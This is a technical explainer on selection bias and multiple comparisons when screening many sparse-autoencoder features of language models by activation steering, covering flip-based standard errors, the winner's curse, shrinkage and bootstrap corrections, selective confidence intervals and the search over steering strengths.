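# Selection bias and multiple comparisons when screening many model features by steering

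## What a feature screen measures

A feature screen is an experiment to find which of a language model's internal features most influence some behaviour. Researchers steer the model along each candidate feature at several strengths, score its answers to a set of questions at each strength, and keep the features with the best scores. Some want to learn which parts of the model matter for arithmetic or for refusing a request, while others want to raise accuracy without retraining. Each score is noisy because it comes from a limited number of questions, so picking the highest scores favours features that scored well partly by chance. Statisticians call this selection bias. How much it distorts the results depends on what each score measures and how noisy that score is.

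### Activations, features and steering

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations there. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used four models of similar size, including Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. The activation at one token and one layer, written h, is therefore a vector with several thousand dimensions, a direction and a length.

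Single numbers in h rarely match anything a person could name, because one number often takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that engineers train to rewrite h in more readable terms. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write its two halves as

a = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·a + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list a. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and training forces nearly all entries of a to zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of h from the few nonzero entries. Each column of the matrix W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, so the SAE expresses h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A *feature* is one of those directions, and it is active on a token when its entry in a is above zero. Training does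 not specify what the features should mean, so people usually name them afterwards by reading the passages on which each one is most active.

Feature dictionaries are large. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features, each covering one layer of one model. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features "out of millions" in Claude 3 Sonnet.

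Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + c·d

Here d is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, and c is the *steering strength*. A negative c steers in the opposite direction. Steering doesn't change the model's weights. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model started talking about the bridge. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add the vector at every token, including those in the prompt, whereas *CorrSteer* (2025) adds it only from the last prompt token onwards. Two experiments with the same formula and the same c can therefore still differ.

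The number c means little on its own, because activation lengths differ greatly between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average lengths of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, at the layers they steered. A strength of 10 is therefore 0.6% of the average length in the Qwen model and 29% in the Llama model. Length also varies between layers of the same model, so Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer, and reports this ratio beside the raw coefficient. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) includes the scaling in the intervention itself, h′ = h + c·‖h‖·d, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this separately for each token and tests fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

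Scaling token by token is the stricter choice. In the Qwen model, the average activation length was 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the generated text, so a fixed strength of 1,000 rose from 63% of that length to 119% once the model began to answer. *CorrSteer* instead sets the strength to the feature's own average activation on examples the model got right. This keeps each feature near its natural range but pushes some features much harder than others. When comparing studies, this report gives strength relative to the typical size of the activations.

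### Why researchers intervene

We can look for important features by recording which ones are active when the behaviour occurs, which takes less compute than steering every candidate. But a feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it, and steering such a feature would not produce the behaviour.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the model Gemma-2-9B. After the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked features by how their activity is associated with the answer. Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though switching off the first changed the activations four times as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so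 it shows that a feature's rank and its effect can differ, but not how much they usually do. They also prove that ordinary text can reveal how the output responds only along the directions in which activations vary. A steering vector can point in a different direction, and two models that behave identically on all the recorded text could respond to it in opposite ways.

Arad and colleagues found the same split by experiment. Some features mostly respond to the input, others mostly change the output, and few do both strongly. Steering with one feature that was active on the word "primary" had no useful effect at low strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. When they kept only features that passed a quick test of their effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold.

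In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) give the clearest warning that steering along a direction that predicts accuracy, the behaviour most screens target, may not improve it. They trained a very small model on an arithmetic puzzle and searched its activations for directions that distinguish sound reasoning from unsound. They found directions that let a simple classifier, towards the end of a solution, rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. But steering along them, in many positions and at many strengths, did not consistently increase the number of correct answers. The directions came from classifiers and averages, not SAE features, and the model had only 3 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large models, but it is reason enough to measure the effect of steering directly.

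### The table of scores

A screen of M features at S strengths produces a table with M rows and S columns. Each cell holds an *accuracy change*, which is the model's accuracy on n questions when steered with that feature at that strength, minus its accuracy on the same questions without steering.

Anthropic's study contains a table of this kind, with 261 cells giving accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, for 29 features at nine strengths each. The researchers wanted to find strengths that leave the model usable. Accuracy held up between −5 and 5 on Anthropic's scale and fell steeply outside that range. They estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, and they attribute the fluctuations in their curves, even close to zero strength, to that sampling. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes a method closer to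 the screens in this report, which scores each feature by the model's accuracy with the feature removed minus its accuracy with nothing changed. That table has only one column because removal has no strength to vary.

### The noise in one cell

A feature screen should use the same questions with and without steering, because a difference in question difficulty could otherwise look like an effect of steering. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to school exams. If one pupil scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point gap is better evidence of a difference between the pupils if both took the same exam.

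Suppose the model gets half its answers right, and researchers test it on 200 questions with steering and a different 200 without. Each accuracy has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The gain is the difference between these two independent accuracies, so its standard error is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 5 points. An improvement of 2 or 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance error.

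With the same questions on both sides, most of the noise cancels, because most answers come out the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the standard error from the question-by-question differences, and for right-or-wrong answers the calculation is short. Give each question a difference D:

- +1 if steering turns a wrong answer right (a fix)
- −1 if it turns a right answer wrong (a break)
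- 0 if the answer stays right or stays wrong

Let a be the share of fixes and b the share of breaks. The average of D is a − b, and that is the accuracy change. The square of D is 1 whenever an answer flips and 0 otherwise, so its average is a + b, the *flip rate*, written f. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, hence

variance of D = f − (a − b)²

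standard error = √((f − (a − b)²)/n)

If fixes and breaks are equally common, the second term is zero and the standard error is √(f/n). Otherwise the term barely matters. For example, with a flip rate of 10% and a real gain of 3 points, it subtracts 0.0009 from 0.10. Questions that never flip affect the noise only through n. A switch from one wrong option to another does not count as a flip, because it doesn't change the score.

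*TIVS* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, uses the same way of counting to explain how accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) had already described such "flips" in compressed models. Steering also produces them. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) steered models that reason at length before answering, and paired each steered run with an unsteered run from the same starting point. The table shows some of their counts for the model OLMo-3-32B beside counts from Nwadike and colleagues.

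| Study | Intervention | Answers | Fixes | Breaks | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | none, model simply run again | 500 | 2.25 | 7.75 | −1.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | "confidence" direction, moderate strength | 500 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 0.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | "commitment" direction, same coefficient | 500 | 5 | 85 | −16.0 |
| Nwadike and colleagues | difference-of-averages direction | 256 | 5 | 4 | +0.4 |
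| Nwadike and colleagues | classifier direction, all 22 attention heads | 256 | 3 | 7 | −1.6 |

The fractional counts are averages over four runs. The first row shows a second run with no steering. Ten of the 500 answers changed because the model samples its words at random, and accuracy moved by one point.

The measured accuracy change depends on which questions are sampled as well as on randomness in the model's wording. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same question would show a different change on a different 200 questions, and researchers want to know the change over all questions of that kind. Wang calls the noise from wording prediction noise and the noise from the choice of questions data noise. The formula above covers both when each question gets one answer per condition. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. The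 formula also assumes that the questions are independent. When several questions concern the same passage, Miller shows that the correct standard error can be much larger, about three times larger on one reading test.

### An example: 500 features, ten strengths, 200 questions

The sections that follow return to one imaginary screen. It has 500 candidate features and ten strengths, with 200 questions behind every cell. When a feature has no true effect on accuracy, steering with it still flips 10% of the answers, half in each direction. On average, then, 20 answers change, ten for the better and ten for the worse. The standard error of each cell is

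√(0.10/200) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points, less than half of the 5 points that separate sets of questions would give. One question is worth half a point, so a useless feature that happens to fix 13 answers and break 7 scores +3. About one useless cell in three will land more than 2.2 points from zero, on one side or the other.

A flip rate of 10% is higher than the 2% to 4% in the milder rows of the table, but Cheng and colleagues began steering only after the model had proposed an answer, which left less for steering to change. The standard error would be 1.2 points at a flip rate of 3% and 3.2 points at 20%, so anyone planning a real screen should measure the rate first.

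The even split between fixes and breaks is also an idealisation, though it has some support. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of nonsense words in front of exam questions. The accuracy of gpt-4.1 on one exam did not change, but its chance of answering a given question correctly shifted by 4.3 points on average, up for some questions and down for others. The shifts did not always balance, since one model gained 8.5 points on a science exam and another lost 5.9 on a test of facts. Strong steering causes more breaks than fixes, as the −16 in the table shows, so the example describes only steering weak enough to leave the model working.

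The full table has 5,000 cells and requires a million steered answers, all compared with a single unsteered run of 200 answers. If that run scores worse than usual by chance, every cell looks a little better than it should. Repeating the unsteered run a few times would reduce this error, and each repeat adds only 200 answers.

The *dev set* is the set of questions that researchers use to choose features and strengths, here the 200. The *held-out set* is a separate set of questions that they use only to measure the final selection. *Top-k selection* keeps the k candidates with the highest scores, so with k = 10 the imaginary screen keeps ten features, each at the strength where it scored highest.

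## Why the top-ranked features look better than they are

A feature's score in a screen is its true effect plus an error. The error averages zero over many repeats of the experiment if researchers pick the feature in advance, but it is positive on average if they pick the feature for its high score. That positive average is the selection bias.

Simon and Simon (2013), in *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap*, define this bias separately for each place in the ranking. Let z be a feature's score and θ its true effect, and let the subscript (k) mark the feature that came k-th. Then

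bias at rank k = E[z₍ₖ₎ − θ₍ₖ₎]

where E is the average over many repeats of the whole screen. A different feature may win each time, so θ₍₁₎ is the true effect of whichever feature won, which need not be the best one.

This bias is commonly called the "winner's curse" or the "optimizer's curse". The first name comes from bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and is likely to lose money. Smith and Winkler (2006) introduced the second in *The Optimizer's Curse*, for the disappointment that follows when people rank options by uncertain estimates and take the top one. A blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that taking the top option is still sound. If all the scores are equally noisy, the highest-scoring feature is the best choice, but it is a mistake to expect it to perform as well as it scored.

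As long as each score is right on average, the winner's bias cannot be negative. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the winner and b the feature with the largest true effect. Then

z(w) − θ(w) ≥ z(w) − θ(b) ≥ z(b) − θ(b)

The left inequality holds because b's true effect is at least as large as w's, and the right one holds because w's score is at least as high as b's. The last expression is the error of one fixed feature, which averages zero, so w's error averages zero or more.

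A feature can have a real effect and still be overestimated. If a feature truly adds 4 points but scores +7, declaring it effective is correct, but the score overstates its effect by 3 points. This differs from a false positive, where the true effect is zero. A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives but makes overestimation worse, because a feature with a modest effect then passes only when a large error raises its score.

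### The best of 500 useless features

At one fixed strength, each of the 500 features in the imaginary screen has a single score. That score is an average over 200 questions, so it closely follows a bell curve, with a standard error σ of 2.2 points. If none of the features affects accuracy, all 500 scores are draws from the same curve, and the best score is the largest of them.

A short argument limits how large it can be on average. Let M be the highest of N such scores. For any positive number t,

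e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ E[e^(tz₁)] + … + E[e^(tz_N)] = N·e^(t²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because e^(tM) is one of the N terms in the sum and the others are positive. The final equality is the standard result for a bell curve. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ. Hence

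E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

For 500 features, the limit is 3.53 standard errors, or 7.9 points. The exact average, calculated numerically, is 3.04 standard errors, or 6.8 points. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of useless features.

| Features | Average best score (standard errors) | Average best score (points) | Upper limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | +3.4 | +4.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +5.6 | +6.8 |
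| 500 | 3.04 | +6.8 | +7.9 |
| 16,000 | 3.96 | +8.9 | +9.8 |

The bias grows quickly at first, then more slowly as more features are screened. Screening ten features produces half as much bias as screening 500, and going from 500 to the 16,000 in a small SAE dictionary adds only about two points. Keeping the candidate list short therefore reduces the bias less than it seems to.

Keeping several top features instead of just one reduces selection bias only a little. The ten best of the 500 useless features score +5.4 on average, and even the tenth scores about +4.6.

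An ordinary confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem either. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) uses the winner among several candidates as its first example of an interval that fails after selection. In this screen, the usual 95% interval around the winner runs from +2.4 to +11.2. Such an interval contains the true value, zero, only if all 500 scores lie below 1.96 standard errors, which has a probability of 0.975^500, or about three in a million.

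These figures assume that the errors of different features are independent. In a real screen, all the features are tested on the same questions, and the model's answer to a borderline question may flip the same way whichever feature is steered. Smith and Winkler point out that such positive correlation reduces the bias. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part that all features share and a separate part with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the separate parts add 4.8 points to the best useless feature's score, instead of 6.8. The shared part moves every score up or down by the same amount, typically 1.6 points in this case, so it does not affect the ranking and cannot be detected from it.

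### When some features do work

Suppose instead that true effects vary between features, following a bell curve with average zero and standard deviation τ. A score is then the sum of a true effect with variance τ² and an independent error with variance σ², so the scores have variance τ² + σ². The covariance between score and true effect is τ², because the error has nothing to do with the true effect. The best prediction of the true effect is a straight line through zero whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the scores:

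E[θ given z] = z · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This fraction, called the *shrinkage factor*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between features. It applies to the top-ranked feature as much as to any other. The ranking depends only on the scores, so once we know a feature's score, we learn nothing more about its true effect from the fact that it ranked highest.

The highest of 500 scores averages 3.04 × √(τ² + σ²), and multiplying this by the shrinkage factor gives the average true effect of the top-scoring feature. The last column of the table shows the average largest true effect among the 500 features.

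| Spread of true effects, τ (points) | Questions | Winner's score | Winner's true effect | Best feature's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | +6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | +7.4 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| 3 | 200 | +11.4 | +7.3 | +9.1 |
| 1 | 2,000 | +3.7 | +2.5 | +3.0 |

It would be hard to tell the first two rows apart by the winner's score alone. In the second row, five-sixths of the variation in scores is noise, so the winner's true effect is about a sixth of its score. Using ten times as many questions would halve the winner's score but double its true effect, because the ranking would pick better features. So a screen with a lower top score can have found a more useful feature.

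If steering lowers accuracy on average, as strong steering does, scores shrink towards that average rather than zero. Suppose steering with the average feature lowers accuracy by 2 points, with τ = 1 and 200 questions. The top-ranked feature then scores about +5.4, but steering with it actually lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points.

### When the bias is small enough to ignore

When true effects average zero, noise accounts for a share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of the top-ranked feature's score, where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ is that of the noise. This share falls to 10% when τ is three times σ. At a flip rate of 10%, that requires 1,000 questions if τ is 3 points and 9,000 if τ is 1 point.

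The bias also vanishes when one feature is so much better than the rest that it would win almost any repeat of the screen. A feature worth 15 points among 499 useless ones would nearly always come first, so its score would be right on average. Smith and Winkler simulated a smaller case, with three options whose true values were equally spaced. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces their original figures, which were too low because of a programming error. In the corrected figures, the winner's bias is 0.85 standard errors when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard error apart (the original article had 0.22), and 0.07 when they are three standard errors apart.

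### Correcting the scores without new questions

The most direct remedy is to measure the chosen features again on fresh questions. Several corrections use only the scores from the original screen, and the simplest applies the shrinkage factor.

Researchers don't know τ, but they can estimate it from the variance of all the scores, which estimates τ² + σ². The flip rate gives σ², and subtracting it leaves an estimate of τ². Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes* because it uses the data to estimate the typical size of the effects. In the imaginary screen with τ = 1, the variance of the scores should be 6, and 500 features are enough to estimate it to within about 0.4. The shrinkage factor would then be between roughly 0.11 and 0.22, which puts the winner's corrected effect between 0.8 and 1.6 points. With only 29 features, the number in Anthropic's study, the correction would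 be little better than a guess, because the variance would be uncertain by about 1.6, which is more than τ² itself.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives each option a shrinkage factor based on its own standard error. This matters for steering because some features flip far more answers than others, which gives their scores larger standard errors, and ranking by raw scores favours those features. For example, a feature that fixes 26 answers out of 200 and breaks 14 scores +6 points, while one that fixes nine and breaks one scores +4. If τ is 2 points, the first score shrinks to about +1.7 and the second to about +2.5, so the order reverses.

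A shrinkage formula that assumes true effects follow a bell curve can fail badly when most features have no effect and a few have large ones, which is plausible for an SAE dictionary. Simon and Simon simulated 1,000 features, 990 with no effect and ten with an effect of six standard errors. The James–Stein method, which shrinks every score by the same proportion, nearly erased the ten real effects. The formula would shrink a score of 6 to about 1.6, even though a score of 6 almost never arises by chance.

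Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, studies a correction that adapts to the shape of the data:

E[θ given z] = z + σ² · (slope of ln f at z)

Here f is a smooth curve drawn through the histogram of all the scores. Where the histogram falls steeply, many more features have slightly lower scores than slightly higher ones, so a feature at that point probably got there by luck, and the formula lowers its score a lot. The formula doesn't change scores where the histogram is flat. If f is a bell curve, the formula gives exactly the shrinkage factor above. In the example with ten real effects, it would shrink the central group of scores towards zero and leave the separate cluster around 6 nearly unchanged.

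The method has become popular in genetics, where researchers screen very large numbers of DNA variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* highlights its main advantage, that it needs an estimate of f but no knowledge of how the true effects are distributed. But the winner is at the edge of the histogram, where there are few scores from which to estimate a slope. Simon and Simon warn that the amount of smoothing can change the answer. In one of their simulations, with five well-separated clusters of features, a common way of fitting f brought almost no improvement, while a more flexible one removed 92% of the squared error.

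Simon and Simon's own proposal is a *bootstrap*, which estimates the bias by imitating the screen on a computer:

1. Treat the measured scores as if they were the true effects.
2. Add fresh random noise to each one, rank the results, and record how far the simulated winner's score exceeds the "true" effect assigned to it.
3. Repeat many times, average the excess, and subtract it from the real winner's score.

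This estimate of the bias tends to be too small. Measured scores are more spread out than true effects, so the simulated screen contains larger real differences than the actual one, which reduces the bias. For 500 useless features, the method would estimate the bias at about 4.8 points when it is really 6.8, leaving the winner with a spurious gain of 2 points. Simon and Simon therefore apply the same method again to estimate the shortfall, which would raise the correction to about 5.7 points in this example.

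In their simulations of 1,000 features, when no feature had an effect, the one-round bootstrap cut the average squared error to 10% of the raw scores' error, the two-round version to 4%, and the best version of Tweedie's formula to 1%. When the true effects varied as much as the noise, all the methods cut it only to between 53% and 56%. Subtracting the exact bias at every rank would have cut it to 52%, because much of the error in that case is ordinary measurement error, which no correction for selection can remove.

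*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) notes that both Efron's and Simon and Simon's methods assume independent estimates, which is doubtful when all features are scored on the same questions. A bootstrap can account for the dependence by resampling questions instead of adding separate noise to each feature. Each round draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and recomputes every feature's score on that draw.

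### Intervals for a feature that has won

Shrinkage and the bootstrap give a single corrected number. To correct an interval for selection, researchers have to account for the fact that they would not be looking at this feature if it had scored lower.

How much the winning score overstates a feature's true effect depends on which feature won. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, derive this bias for a contest between two options. We can apply their result to two features whose true effects differ by 3.2 points, with the same noise as in the imaginary screen. The better feature wins 84% of the time, and its score is then about half a point too high. When the worse feature wins, its score is about 2.4 points too high, because it needed more luck to win.

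Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) built confidence intervals that hold for the particular option that won. As Berman and colleagues describe the method, it replaces the usual bell curve for the winner's score with one cut off at the runner-up's score, since a lower score would not have won. It then finds the true effects compatible with the observed score under this truncated curve. When the top two scores are close, the method can rule out very little, because a mediocre feature that barely won would also score just above the cut-off.

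In a large screen, the top two scores are usually close. Among 500 features with no true effect, the highest score averages +6.8 and the second highest +6.1. For a screen with those two scores, the conditional 95% interval runs from about −20 to +10.5 points. This contains the true value of zero but is too wide to be useful.

The same authors offer a *hybrid* interval to limit how far the interval can extend. It considers only true effects that fall inside a second interval, which is wide enough to cover all the options at once. With the settings that Berman and colleagues use, the hybrid interval in this example could not extend below about −3. However, its guarantee is weaker. As *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains, the hybrid interval contains the true effect 95% of the time on average over all the features that might have ranked first, but not necessarily for the one that did.

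*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stronger guarantee by making the selection slightly random. Its method draws the winning set at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the set's total score, instead of always taking the top k. Researchers know how likely each set was to be selected, so they can correct for the selection exactly, and they avoid the sharp cut-off that causes problems when scores are close. In a simulated example, an older conditional method gave intervals about six times as long, while the random selection chose features nearly as good as the ordinary top k. Researchers have to use the method when they choose the features, so it can't correct a screen that has already taken its top ten.

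### Which correction to use

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments, mostly with two options and 20 to 100 observations in total. They ran each setting 20,000 times and varied the true gap between the options from zero to one standard deviation of the individual outcomes. They also separated three quantities that people often confuse. In the imaginary screen with τ = 1 and 200 questions, the averages are:

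- The winner's score exceeds its own true effect by 6.2 points (the *selective* winner's curse).
- The winner's score exceeds the true effect of the best feature by 4.4 points (the *global* winner's curse).
- The winner is truly 1.8 points worse than the best feature (the *regret*).

The regret is always the difference between the other two figures. Someone deciding whether to deploy a steered model needs the selective figure, because it concerns the feature they would actually use.

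No method was best at everything. When the options were equally good, the uncorrected score had a large upward bias. Cross-fitting, which selects on one half of the data, measures on the other half and then swaps them, had almost none. Some bootstrap corrections pushed the estimate below the true value, most clearly a version that resamples only a small part of the data (in one setting, 7 observations out of 100). Estimates from such small samples are noisier than those from the real experiment, so the correction overestimates the bias.

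The uncorrected score sometimes had the smallest squared error at gaps of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, and it was best on every measure at gaps of 0.8 or more. At those larger gaps, the better option nearly always won, so there was little bias to remove, and correcting for it only added noise. But few feature screens have such a clear winner. Depending on the sample size, a gap of 0.8 is 1.8 to 4 standard errors of the difference between the two options, which is equivalent to a true lead of roughly 6 to 13 points over the runner-up in the imaginary screen.

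Berman and colleagues also ran simulations based on real data from Optimizely, a platform on which companies test versions of their websites. These simulations are closer to a feature screen, because they had up to ten options and 82% of the options had no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few options, and shrinkage and the bootstrap caught up as the number grew. Squared error was smallest for shrinkage with few options and for the bootstrap with more. Ten is still far from 500, but a longer list should favour shrinkage, because it provides more scores from which to estimate the spread of true effects.

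Choosing by the uncorrected scores gave the lowest regret in every setting, because it uses all the data to pick the top feature. When features are about equally noisy, researchers can therefore rank them by uncorrected score and correct only the effect they report.

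## What searching over steering strengths adds

The calculations for 500 useless features assumed that researchers steer them all at one strength. The full imaginary screen tries each feature at ten strengths and keeps the best one, so it takes a maximum twice, first over the ten strengths for each feature and then over the 500 features. The first maximum makes a useless feature look helpful even before researchers compare it with other features.

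If the errors at the ten strengths were independent, the highest would average 1.54 standard errors, or +3.4 points. In practice, steering a little harder along the same direction tends to flip many of the same answers. If every pair of strengths has correlation ρ, each error splits into a shared part and a separate part, just as it did for correlated features:

highest error = σ·(√ρ·x₀ + √(1 − ρ)·max(x₁, …, x₁₀))

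The x's are independent draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part averages zero, so the average of the highest error is √(1 − ρ) times the figure for independent strengths. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to do this kind of conversion for every rank. With a correlation of 0.8, the +3.4 points become 3.4 × √0.2, or about +1.5.

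That is small compared with the +6.8 of the top-ranked useless feature, but it applies to all 500. About 77% of them would score above zero at their best strength, so charting each feature's best score would make most of them look helpful.

### The effective number of comparisons

If each feature scored the same at all ten strengths, the screen would make only 500 distinct comparisons, and the highest score from a useless feature would average +6.8. If its scores were independent across strengths, there would be 5,000 comparisons and the average would be +8.2. With a correlation of 0.8 between strengths, a numerical calculation gives +7.9. About 2,900 independent comparisons would produce the same average, and statisticians call that figure the *effective number* of comparisons.

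The effective number of comparisons rises as the required score gets more extreme. For a single feature, the best of ten correlated scores, one per strength, averages +1.5, between the best of two independent scores (+1.3) and the best of three (+1.9). Multiplying by 500 features gives 1,000 to 1,500 comparisons, which is too low for the whole screen. The highest score among 500 features comes from the far edge of the bell curve, where two correlated scores seldom land together, so the extra strengths add more comparisons there.

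Geneticists have the same problem, because neighbouring DNA variants are correlated. Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled*, define the effective number by working backwards from a threshold. If each test must reach significance level a to keep the chance of any false positive in the whole study at A, then

effective number = ln(1 − A)/ln(1 − a)

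They checked several shortcuts that estimate the effective number of tests from the correlations alone. One of their examples is built much like a feature screen, with 1,000 tests in 100 blocks of ten and a correlation of 0.7 within each block. Three of the shortcuts, applied block by block, gave 400, 559 and 582 effective tests. With the resulting thresholds, at least one false positive occurred 9.3%, 6.9% and 6.7% of the time, against a target of 5%. Interpolating between their results gives a correct number near 800.

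For ten strengths with a correlation of 0.8, the same three formulas give 3.0, 4.2 and 4.7 effective strengths per feature. The resulting total of 1,500 to 2,400 effective tests for the screen is again too low. Counting all 5,000 cells is safer and only raises the expected best score from +7.9 to +8.2.

### Estimating the correlation from stored answers

Researchers can estimate the correlation between two cells' errors from answers they already have. Each cell's score is the average of its question-by-question differences D, so the errors have the same correlation as the two cells' D's have across questions.

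Both cells use the same unsteered run, which makes the calculation easy. If the unsteered answer to a question was wrong, steering can only fix it, and if it was right, steering can only break it. Two strengths therefore never flip the same question in opposite directions. The product of their D's is 1 when both flip the question and 0 otherwise. When fixes and breaks balance,

correlation = (share of questions that flip at both strengths)/√(f₁·f₂)

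where f₁ and f₂ are the two flip rates. If 20 of the 200 answers flip at each strength and 16 of those flips are on the same questions, the correlation is 0.8. Distant strengths are less correlated, even if every answer that flips at the weaker one also flips at the stronger. With 10 flips at one strength and 40 at the other, the correlation cannot exceed 0.5.

Twenty flips are too few to pin down the correlation for one feature, so it is better to average over all 500. Because the correlation differs from pair to pair, a simulation is also better than a single value of ρ:

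1. Resample the 200 questions, as in the bootstrap for correlated features.
2. Recompute a feature's ten scores, subtract the original score from each, and record the highest result.
3. Average over many rounds to get the best-strength bias for a feature whose true effect is the same at every strength.

The simulation also accounts for unequal noise. Stronger steering flips more answers, so its scores have larger standard errors. Picking the best score therefore favours strong settings that haven't yet begun to lower accuracy, because chance can inflate their scores the most.

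### Four rules for choosing a strength

The table compares four rules, assuming equal noise at every strength and a correlation of 0.8 between strengths.

| Rule | Best of 500 useless features (points) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed strength for all features | +6.8 | misses features that need a different strength |
| Each feature's best score | +7.9 | adds a second maximum |
| Average over all ten strengths, the simplest fitted curve | +6.2 | dilutes effects that appear at only a few strengths |
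| Highest strength that passes a limit | +6.8 | the limit is noisy too |

Using a fixed strength adds no bias, but the best value can vary a lot between concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) searched for the best strength for each concept on validation data. For one kind of steering vector in a Qwen model, the chosen multiplier ranged from 1 to 7 across four language-related concepts. A fixed multiplier of 1 might have missed some of these effects.

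Choosing each feature's best score adapts to such differences but adds the extra bias. Averaging over features afterwards doesn't remove this bias, because it is positive for each one. For example, *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compares SAE features with its own steering method at seven strengths each, takes the best score for each of ten concepts, and averages the ten. With independent errors, the best of seven would be 1.35 standard errors too high on average, and so would the average of the ten. The SAE features scored zero at every strength for nine of the concepts, so the search can have helped them very little, though it could have helped the other method more.

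Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show how to choose a strength for each feature without inflating its score. They tested each SAE feature at 20 strengths on 20 instructions. They then chose the strength on 15 of the instructions, scored it on the other five, rotated the groups, and repeated the process ten times with new splits. Each reported score therefore comes from instructions not used to choose the strength. *AxBench* (2025), the benchmark they built on, also picks a strength by its overall score, but Jørgensen and Hansen report that it used five examples for choosing and five for testing. Such a small sample makes a poor choice of strength more likely, but it doesn't inflate the test score.

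A fitted *dose–response curve* uses all ten scores at once. The simplest version assumes a flat response and averages the scores. The average has a standard error √(0.8 + 0.2/10) ≈ 0.91 times that of a single cell, so averaging ten correlated scores removes only 9% of the noise. A curve with a peak fits real effects better, but it brings back some of the search over strengths because researchers then report its highest point. The bias should still be smaller than with the best raw score, since one score that is high by chance can't pull a smooth curve all the way up to its own level.

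The fitted curve also has to match the shape of the response. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses a "steerability" score, which is the slope of a straight line fitted across the tested strengths, but its own data are inconsistent with a straight-line response. When the true response is curved, two studies of the same feature can get different slopes just because they tested different strengths.

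### When the limit itself is noisy

The fourth rule is to steer as hard as possible without degrading the output too much. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proposes a two-step version. Researchers first find the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, and search only below it. Within that range, they choose the strength that has the largest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. OpenAI has also used a coherence limit to set strengths in a feature screen.

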